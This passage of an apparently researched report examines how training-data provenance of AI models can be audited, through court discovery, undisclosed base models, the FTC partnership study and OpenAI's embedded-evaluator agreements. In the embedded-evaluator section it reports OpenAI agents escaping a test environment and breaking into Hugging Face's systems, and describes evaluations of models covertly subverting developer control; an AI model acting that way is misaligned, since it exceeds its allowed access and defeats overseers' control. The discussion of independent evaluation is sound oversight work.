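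Larkfield would have to tell the authors and the publisher that a confidentiality agreement covered the licence, send the publisher the request, and let it inspect what Larkfield planned to hand over. If the publisher did nothing for 14 days, Larkfield could produce the licence. If the publisher asked the court for protection in time, Larkfield would have to wait for a ruling, and the publisher would normally pay the cost of seeking that protection.

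The opposite happens in a voluntary audit, where the licence stays confidential if the publisher doesn't respond. The procedure also doesn't require a compelled-disclosure clause in the contract, so it would apply to an agreement like NVIDIA's that has none. But few people would see the licence. A company can mark its agreements with third parties for outside lawyers only, so even the other side's own legal staff can't see them unless the company or the third party consents in writing. Outside experts can see them after signing an NDA.

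Courts have been less willing to help when plaintiffs demand licences from companies they have not sued. In *Tremblay*, the authors wanted Reuters to produce its AI licences, including the one with Meta, as well as negotiation records, internal valuations and the licensed content. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman refused on March 5, 2025. He called the material "undeniably confidential commercial information", but did not treat its confidentiality as decisive.

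Illman applied a test called substantial need, which requires anyone demanding confidential business information from a company outside the lawsuit to show a concrete need for it. The authors wanted to use the Meta deal as evidence that developers pay for training data. A market for licences, they argued, would weaken OpenAI's fair-use defence and help them calculate damages. Illman replied that they had not explained why OpenAI's own documents or an expert witness could not prove the same thing. He also doubted that a licence for news would reveal much about the value of their books.

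The authors did not need the licence to find out what OpenAI had trained on, so the order is a limited guide to an audit of training provenance. A plaintiff who claimed that a developer had exceeded the terms of a particular licence would have a much stronger case for seeing that licence.

As a compromise, Reuters had offered to produce all of its signed agreements on AI training data, including Meta's. The authors' lawyers turned this down and then lost the motion. Reuters evidently believed it could arrange to disclose the Meta contract in a lawsuit, whatever that contract required.

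The authors did better with Microsoft, which was not a defendant in that case either. It agreed to produce its agreements with OpenAI, as well as contracts from 2019 onwards that gave either company the right to train language models on text. In an order dated a day after the Reuters ruling, Illman decided that this was enough and refused the authors' request for Microsoft's internal documents (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re: Outstanding Issues*, 2025). The authors' lawyers could therefore expect to read the two developers' agreements, which the public knows mainly from announcements.

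Developers have also asked for licensing documents. *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) records that OpenAI and Microsoft requested documents about the Times's revenue, web traffic and licensing. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied those requests in December 2024, and the companies contested her rulings before the trial judge.

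In the disputes over Reuters and Microsoft, the authors had to meet a higher standard because the documents were confidential. The outcome depended on how much they needed each document and what the company holding it had already offered.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the pirated books

*Bartz* produced the most detailed public account so far of how a leading developer acquired its books. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, including a large collection called LibGen. It had kept them in a permanent central library and used some for training. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

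Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the copies Anthropic had bought. He did not accept that later training excused downloading pirated copies. *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets* quotes his statement that "such piracy of otherwise available copies is inherently, irredeemably infringing". The authors' remaining claim was therefore about where the copies came from.

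Anthropic had no licence for these books, so no licensor's confidentiality terms stopped it from disclosing them. Before the lawsuit, the company itself chose not to. An auditor who asked only for Anthropic's data licences would have missed the books.

Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, and the settlement produced a public list of about 480,000 books that authors could search for their own work. Few companies have revealed as much about individual items in their collections. But the list covers only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so it is far shorter than an inventory of what Anthropic downloaded. A title's presence on the list also doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a particular model on that book. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, which is a sensible remedy for the authors but leaves future auditors without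 the originals.

Some of the court papers were still closed to the public after the settlement. The *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) dealt with outstanding requests to keep material secret, including papers from the fair-use dispute that Alsup had already decided.

Other plaintiffs have had to start discovery again. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics asked for documents about its use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to acquire books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Deferring in Part Discovery Dispute* (2025) granted part of the request and postponed a decision on the rest. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Anthropic then asked the court to stop the publishers from publicly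 disclosing data Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries. It argued that the publishers were trying to turn their case into "Bartz II".

Alsup's reasoning has also influenced the cases against OpenAI, which had deleted data that came from LibGen. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, because they could show whether it had infringed knowingly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) notes that such a finding would increase the damages. A court can demand these messages and question the people who wrote them, but few auditors could obtain such evidence, and searching the surviving data would not explain why a dataset was missing.

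### Limits of courts as auditors

Discovery is slow. The New York suits began in 2023, but the parties did not ask Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial until September 2026. In March 2026, Wang was still ordering OpenAI to produce evidence, including 88 million records of its models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By then, GPT-4, the subject of the January 2025 order in *Tremblay*, had been on the market for three years. Findings that take this long can support a claim for damages, but they come too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on a new model.

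Discovery is also expensive. The newspapers had to pay lawyers and experts for those 150 hours of searches, then pay again to repeat work that OpenAI had erased. Large publishers can afford this, and individual authors can sometimes join a class action whose lawyers expect a share of the payout. A researcher who suspects that a model learned from poisoned data has no comparable way to finance a lawsuit and usually has no legal claim to bring. Discovery begins only when someone sues, whereas some statutes now require training-data summaries even if no one does.

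Much of the evidence remains secret even after the lawyers have read it. When the newspapers opposed OpenAI's request for summary judgment in October 2026, they redacted parts of their 76-page brief and filed the full version under seal. The same day, OpenAI filed a largely sealed reply to the authors' request, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

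In the public version of their brief, the newspapers contend that OpenAI designed the software that extracted text from web pages to strip out copyright management information, such as authors' names and copyright notices. OpenAI disputes the newspapers' case, and Stein has not ruled on it. If the newspapers are right, an auditor reading the cleaned text would often have to work out its origin from other records.

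The New York protective order creates no presumption that confidential material will stay sealed once a party files it with the court, and it lets parties challenge a confidentiality label at any time. Music publishers used a similar right against Anthropic, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Sealing Order Relating to Discovery Disputes* (2025). But these challenges take time and money, and a party that already has the evidence it needs may see little reason to publish it.

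After the case ends, recipients have 60 days to return or destroy the protected material. Their lawyers may keep archive copies of filings, expert reports and their own work, but the duty of confidentiality continues until the court or the company that produced the material lifts it. A settlement can therefore end the search before anyone has published the results, and the next plaintiff may have to repeat it.

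The legal claim also limits what the lawyers can look for. In *Kadrey*, the judge reasoned that fine-tuning data containing no copies of the plaintiffs' books would seem irrelevant to their copyright claim. Such data might still contain poisoned documents, leaked test questions or another company's chatbot answers.

If an expert for the newspapers found FrontierMath problems in OpenAI's training data, that could show whether OpenAI had kept its promise to Epoch not to train on them. But the New York order allows recipients to use protected material only for the lawsuit. If the same restriction applied to the training data, the expert could not tell Epoch, and the newspapers' lawyers would have little reason to mention mathematics problems to the judge.

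## Models built on another developer's model

A developer that starts from another company's model inherits the effects of training data it may never have seen. If the newspapers suing OpenAI searched such a developer's own data and found none of their articles, the base model could still have been trained on them. The newspapers would need the base model's name to know which company to ask next.

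A developer may withhold the name of its base model because a contract forbids disclosure, as Larkfield's agreement with its partner did, or because it wants credit for the whole model. Customers see the same omission in both cases. A developer without such a contract can name the base model whenever it likes, but Larkfield needed its partner to release it from the agreement first. Publicly known cases probably understate how often contracts are the reason, since outsiders never hear of a base model that a contract has kept secret.

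### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, released the model Composer 2 in March 2026. The company built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone download. Anysphere's launch post did not mention Kimi.

According to a post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone spotted the name of Composer 2's base model in a web address and published the discovery on X. If Anysphere had used a neutral label instead, outsiders would have had to rely on statistical tests of whether two models are related.

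Anysphere confirmed Composer 2's base model when users pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, Anysphere's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. That split is a poor guide to how much Moonshot's training still affects Composer 2, because further training would not necessarily remove the effects of any poisoned documents or leaked test questions in Moonshot's data.

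The forum user also quoted Kimi K2.5's public licence, which requires a commercial product to prominently display the Kimi name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The condition also covers derivative works, so training the model further did not exempt Anysphere. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts the company's reported revenue at over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold.

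The public licence therefore required Anysphere to name Kimi, whereas an NDA would forbid it. Moonshot employees accused Anysphere of violating the licence, then deleted their posts. Moonshot's official account later said that Anysphere had used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, under an authorised commercial partnership.

That explanation may settle whether Anysphere had permission, but it makes the terms harder to check. The commercial deal could have replaced the public licence and dropped the attribution requirement, or left the requirement in place. An auditor would have to read the contract with Fireworks to find out, which might require Fireworks' consent.

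The evidence suggests that the company chose not to name Kimi, rather than being barred by contract from doing so. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of the company, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. A secrecy clause would have been a better excuse, but neither company's reported statements mention one. The Fireworks deal may still have contained such a clause, which the other side waived once Kimi's name became public.

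An auditor of Composer 2 now has one advantage over Larkfield's auditor, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and test it. But the weights do not come with a record of their training data, and Moonshot, which has that record, may have no contract with Anysphere that obliges it to help. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, so an auditor of that model would face the same problem.

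### Apple's models and Google's Gemini

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which they described as "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models will help run features such as a more personalised Siri.

Apple's customers therefore know which family of models to ask about. But the statement does not specify a version of Gemini or explain what "based on" means. The phrase could cover several methods, and the location of the training records would depend on which one was used.

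| How Apple might use Gemini | What Apple could show an auditor | What the auditor would need from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Take Gemini's weights and train them further | The version it received and the data it added | The record of how Google trained that version |
| Train its own models on Gemini's answers | The prompts, the answers and its other training data | The record for the version that wrote the answers |
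| Have Google build a model to order | Its instructions to Google and its own test results | Nearly the whole training record |

Apple could also combine these methods, using one for the model on a phone, for example, and another for a larger model on its servers. In each case, the auditor would need information from Google to complete the lineage. Google, like Larkfield's partner, might have promised secrecy to its own suppliers.

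The statement is more specific about privacy. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, will continue to run on Apple devices and Apple's Private Cloud Compute system. That helps people who want to know where their messages go, but it doesn't show what Google trained Gemini on.

Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms of their agreement. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. The contract evidently allowed the companies to jointly name Gemini, but it is unclear whether it allows Apple to reveal the version and the method. The absence of both from a short announcement is weak evidence of a restriction, because companies often leave out details that they are free to share.

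### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft published the most detailed account of its partnership with OpenAI on October 28, 2025, when the companies signed a new agreement (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential development methods, run through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that happens first.

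The research category includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or for research. It excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to these. Microsoft may therefore be entitled to much of what an auditor of an OpenAI model would request. But the announcement does not mention training data or whether either company may show the other's secrets to an outsider.

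Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, thresholds on computing power apply to the resulting models. This term implies that Microsoft can build its own models with OpenAI's technology, so an auditor of a Microsoft model would have good reason to ask whether the company had done so.

In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the terms between them had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). They listed the contract's definition of AGI among the unchanged terms but did not quote it, so outsiders could not judge how close Microsoft was to losing its rights to the research methods.

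Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. The announcement did not address the research methods.

| Announcement | Microsoft's rights to models and products | Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Through 2032 | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that comes first |
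| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Through 2032, no longer exclusive | Not mentioned |

The amendment also changed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which had been due to continue until the panel verified AGI. The payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the AGI condition on them is gone. The companies may have dropped AGI from the terms on research methods too, left those terms unchanged, or ended Microsoft's access to the methods. An outsider who cites the October terms could be describing rights that no longer exist.

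Ending exclusivity could also complicate model lineage. If OpenAI can now license its models to other developers, more companies may build on them, each under its own confidential agreement.

Microsoft and OpenAI may each be barred from publishing their contract without the other's consent. But if they are the only parties to it, they could agree to publish the parts on access to models and methods, which they have already summarized publicly. Withholding what the summary leaves out is therefore a joint decision.

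### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC did not need the companies' consent. Its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) sets out what its staff learned.

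The Commission used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to file reports and answer written questions even without a specific law-enforcement purpose. It demanded all agreements behind each partnership, including term sheets, attachments and side letters. A side letter is a separate document that adds to or changes a contract, so someone who reads only the main agreement can miss important terms. The Commission also asked for internal strategy documents. It sent orders to both sides of each partnership, so it could compare their accounts.

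Staff found that several partnerships gave the cloud companies access to their partners' core technology, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise it. The documents described access to model specifications and development methods. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed what the partners might share, including insights into pretraining algorithms, which govern the first and largest stage of training.

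At least one partnership also let employees of one company work in the other's teams. A company in the study called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Contracts and data inventories would record little of what engineers told each other, so an auditor tracing how one company's methods influenced another's model would have to interview the engineers.

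The finding most relevant to lineage is that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, a practice known as distillation. It wrote internally that this could "accelerate our development efforts". Another cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly. At least one AI developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products.

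The staff report does not identify which company (Microsoft, Amazon or Google) planned to use its partner's outputs, or establish whether it went ahead. A customer reading the report learns that one of these three large suppliers may sell models built on another developer's model without disclosing it, but cannot tell which supplier or which models.

Section 6(f) of the Act allows the Commission to publish information when disclosure would serve the public interest. Under that section and section 21(d), staff aggregated or anonymised information where necessary to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The published report also blacks out names, parts of quotations and many references to company documents. The Commission obtained the agreements despite any confidentiality terms the partners had signed, but the limits on what it could publish kept much of the detail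 from the public.

The Commission designed the study to examine competition, not to audit training provenance. It asked about exclusive rights, influence over decisions and access to computing power, but did not ask for the lineage of each model. The companies supplied information only through September 2024, so their answers predate the latest Microsoft–OpenAI terms and Apple's deal with Google. Section 6(b) covers annual reports as well as special ones, so the Commission could ask again and include direct questions about base models and distillation.

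### Why buyers and governments want to know

Some developers now advertise their models' lineage. At its Build conference, Microsoft (2026) promoted one of its own models as having "zero distillation" and a clean, commercially licensed data lineage. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* interprets this as a pitch to businesses worried about legal trouble over training data, and notes that Microsoft had not yet fully explained how it licensed the data.

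Buyers cannot use the FTC study to check Microsoft's promise. The cloud company that planned to train on its partner's outputs may not have been Microsoft, and a plan from 2024 or earlier does not show how a model released in 2026 was trained. The promise also covers only distillation. A model trained without distillation can still draw on another developer's code or research methods, and Microsoft had rights to both under the October 2025 agreement.

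American politicians are more concerned about national security. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The investigation covered the models' origins, data and training, as well as possible unauthorised distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The full report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee, finds that such models are already widely used but that much of this use is hard to track. Once downloaded, a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of where it came from.

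The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere. Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

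Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them. The committees noted that spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. An auditor would find no supply contract or invoice from the developer. These companies also had no commercial contract with the model's developer that could have forbidden them to name it.

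A buyer that learns late which base model a product uses may find that model hard to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system would take six months. Testing the finished product may not give enough warning, since Chinese models, the chairs conclude, can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A buyer that knows the base model can at least check for weaknesses others have already found in it.

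The base model's name may also not reveal a product's full training provenance. The chairs argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. An American product could therefore be built on a Chinese model that was trained on the outputs of another American company's model without permission. The company selling the product might not know this, even if it fully disclosed the base model.

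The investigation is stronger evidence about the three companies than about the American economy, because three selected companies cannot show how many others use Chinese models or conceal that they do. The chairs were also making a case for American alternatives, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report calls its case studies "illustrative, not exhaustive". But the figures from Airbnb and DoorDash are direct evidence that large consumer services depend on Chinese models.

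The committees could also tell the public more about particular companies than the FTC staff did. They published names and usage figures, though they put some material in a classified annex. They reported that Anysphere planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

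*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including a standard for where companies source their models and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the components in an AI system. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A company could not reliably comply with such a ban unless its suppliers told it which base models they had used.

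The Trump administration has considered a simpler rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters sources described the rule as a way to discourage the practice without new restrictions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear in November whether the idea was gaining support.

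A company's reporting duty would depend on how far back in a model's lineage the rule reached. Suppose an American bank writes software with Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If the rule covered only models that Chinese companies supply, the bank would have nothing to report, because Anysphere is American. If it also covered models built on Chinese ones, the bank would have to name Kimi K2.5. At launch, it could have done so only if Anysphere had told it.

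A bill of materials that listed Kimi K2.5 would still omit any models whose outputs Moonshot had used in training. That information would have to come from Moonshot, and a rule that applied only to American companies could not require Moonshot to disclose it.

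## OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators

Unlike the FTC, which could order developers to hand over their contracts, an evaluator invited in by a developer sees only what the developer agrees to show. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to host embedded evaluators from four organisations. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and METR assesses what models can do and how they misbehave. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' inner workings.

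The embedded evaluators' first assessments concern alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. OpenAI did not invite them to audit training provenance. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI's examples include source code, model checkpoints and training data, which a provenance auditor would also want. The agreements are therefore useful evidence of how far a leading developer will open its training records when no law requires it.

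### The Hugging Face investigation and Apollo's proposals

Pressure for this kind of access grew after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

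That redaction right covered almost everything the investigators could learn from OpenAI itself. The list of questions also restricted them by excluding anything nobody had thought to ask beforehand. Unless one of the seven questions dealt with training data, an investigator who noticed something odd in that data had no agreed right to pursue it.

METR took part in the investigation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, identifies Korbak as METR's technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI has since parted ways with all three over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

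Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that external evaluators needed to work inside AI companies much earlier. It noted that outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, but that the Hugging Face incident arose well before that stage. It added that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, and that many depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

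A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings barely influenced the developer's decisions. It called its principles a minimal starting point.

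An evaluator could test some claims about provenance this way, for instance by searching the training records for evidence against Microsoft's "zero distillation" promise. But developers choose which claims to make. If OpenAI makes no claim about where its data came from, an evaluator who works only from claims has nothing to test.

Apollo Research has also described what it would examine in a training run: intermediate checkpoints, fine-tuning datasets, the environments in which models practise tasks, reward signals, rollouts (records of a model's attempts at those tasks), and the developer's response to warning signs. An evaluator with all of this could trace much of a model's later training. But the proposal covers only post-training, the work done after a model has learned from its main body of text. It would probably miss a licensed news archive or a pirated library, because a developer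 would be more likely to use those at the earlier stage.

### What the companies promised and then sought

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication.

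Delaying disclosure makes sense if an evaluator finds poisoned data that an attacker could exploit. It is harder to justify if the evaluator finds that a developer used data without permission, because a prospective customer would want to know at once.

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared for their trade secrets. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) summarises more of the report. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that demand.

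Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. That right is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control", at least for the new firms.

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. Its terms had been stricter a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who tested models before release. These testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on their work.

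The 2025 excerpts define confidential information broadly, including the outputs of unreleased models, information about OpenAI's suppliers, and the terms of the contract itself. A tester who learned which vendor had supplied a dataset could not have named the vendor without permission, or explained the unpublished clause forbidding this. One excerpt requires a recipient who is legally compelled to disclose information to try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let the other party take part in the proceedings. The same excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

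Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract, already in use at some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If this summary is right, some developers have accepted far more generous terms than any OpenAI is known to have offered.

### The four agreements compared

OpenAI and the evaluators have described the November agreements with Apollo and Transluce in more detail than those with METR and Goodfire. A dash in the table marks a term that is not known.

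| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Team members whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Materials | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and some researchers | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts of past training and evaluation runs, and safety documents | Model internals |
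| Scope | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer's control | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment planned | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
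| Publication | Two reports, with limits on the use of employees' statements | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Audience | The public | — | The public, with an unredacted version for a board committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for the programme, including a secure on-site environment, a process for disputes, and cooling-off periods related to conflicts of interest.

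METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI specified. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, so the rollouts would show an evaluator many of the tasks the model practised on. The evaluator could use them to find a test question that had leaked into that stage of training, but would learn little about the text OpenAI had used earlier or whether OpenAI had the right to use it.

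Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

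If such a list gave the reason for each refusal, it could help outsiders work out whether OpenAI refused because of a contract or by its own preference. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, and readers of the list could do the same.

Transluce faces a stricter publication limit on internal-only models. OpenAI is giving Transluce access to at least one, but Transluce cannot publish results about it. This could obscure a model's lineage as well as its behaviour. If OpenAI had trained a released model on answers from an internal one, Transluce might have to omit the internal model's role from its public report. It is unclear whether the restriction would end if OpenAI later released the internal model. Under the 2025 terms, a model stopped being "non-public" on release.

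The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, normally after raising them with its contact at the company. The committee could overturn a refusal by the company, but unlike a judge, it is part of OpenAI's own structure.

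Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still find problems that the other three miss. But a customer who wants to check OpenAI's claims about its training will probably learn less from advice to OpenAI's researchers than from a public report.

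Several critics say that none of the four assessors has the access Altman promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Internal messages would also matter to a provenance audit, as they did in the dispute over why OpenAI had deleted pirated books.

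OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agreed that the terms break Altman's promise, but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the evaluators were credible.

### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo's agreement restricts whom its staff can talk to, as well as what they can publish. OpenAI approves a list of employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though they can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An engineer worried about the source of a dataset therefore could not discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved that engineer.

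Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable in part because an engineer may misremember where a dataset came from or know only part of its history, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But if Apollo has no other evidence for a true statement, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by not attesting to it.

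OpenAI may then ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the draft report, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

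Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer that secretly trained on answers from another company's chatbot, hosted evaluators on these terms, and an approved engineer told them about the chatbot.

1. The evaluators ask Larkfield for a formal statement. If it confirms the engineer's account, they can put the information in their draft.
2. If Larkfield declines, they look for proof in the records. The logs of the chatbot's answers would be enough, as long as their access covers them.
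3. If they find the logs, they can report that Larkfield trained on another model's answers. Larkfield may ask them to remove extracts from the logs as confidential, but it cannot ask them to remove the finding only because it is embarrassing.
4. If they cannot get the logs, they can report that Larkfield declined to confirm something an employee had told them, and explain how this limits their conclusions.

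Readers might learn very little from the last outcome. Larkfield could have refused to confirm anything from a serious breach to a trivial detail, and it is unclear how precisely the evaluators could describe the subject of the missing statement.

Larkfield might also accept the sentence about another model's answers but ask the evaluators to remove the chatbot's name, which is part of their finding, because it considers its choice of training data confidential. Customers would then learn about Larkfield's problem without the chatbot's owner learning that it had a claim.

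The wording about unfavourable findings therefore protects an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence for them. Its value also depends on who decides when OpenAI and the evaluator disagree. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may "request" redactions, which suggests that Apollo can object, but the terms do not show who would make the final decision.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

The first public disagreement was about access. In early December 2026, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused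 of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because Meinke was describing the full scope of access and Chen the initial access. OpenAI may have meant to begin with one part of training and add more later, while Apollo understood that part to be all it would get. Chen's quoted reply does not specify what OpenAI intended to provide or when. The relevant passage of the agreement might clarify this if either side published it.

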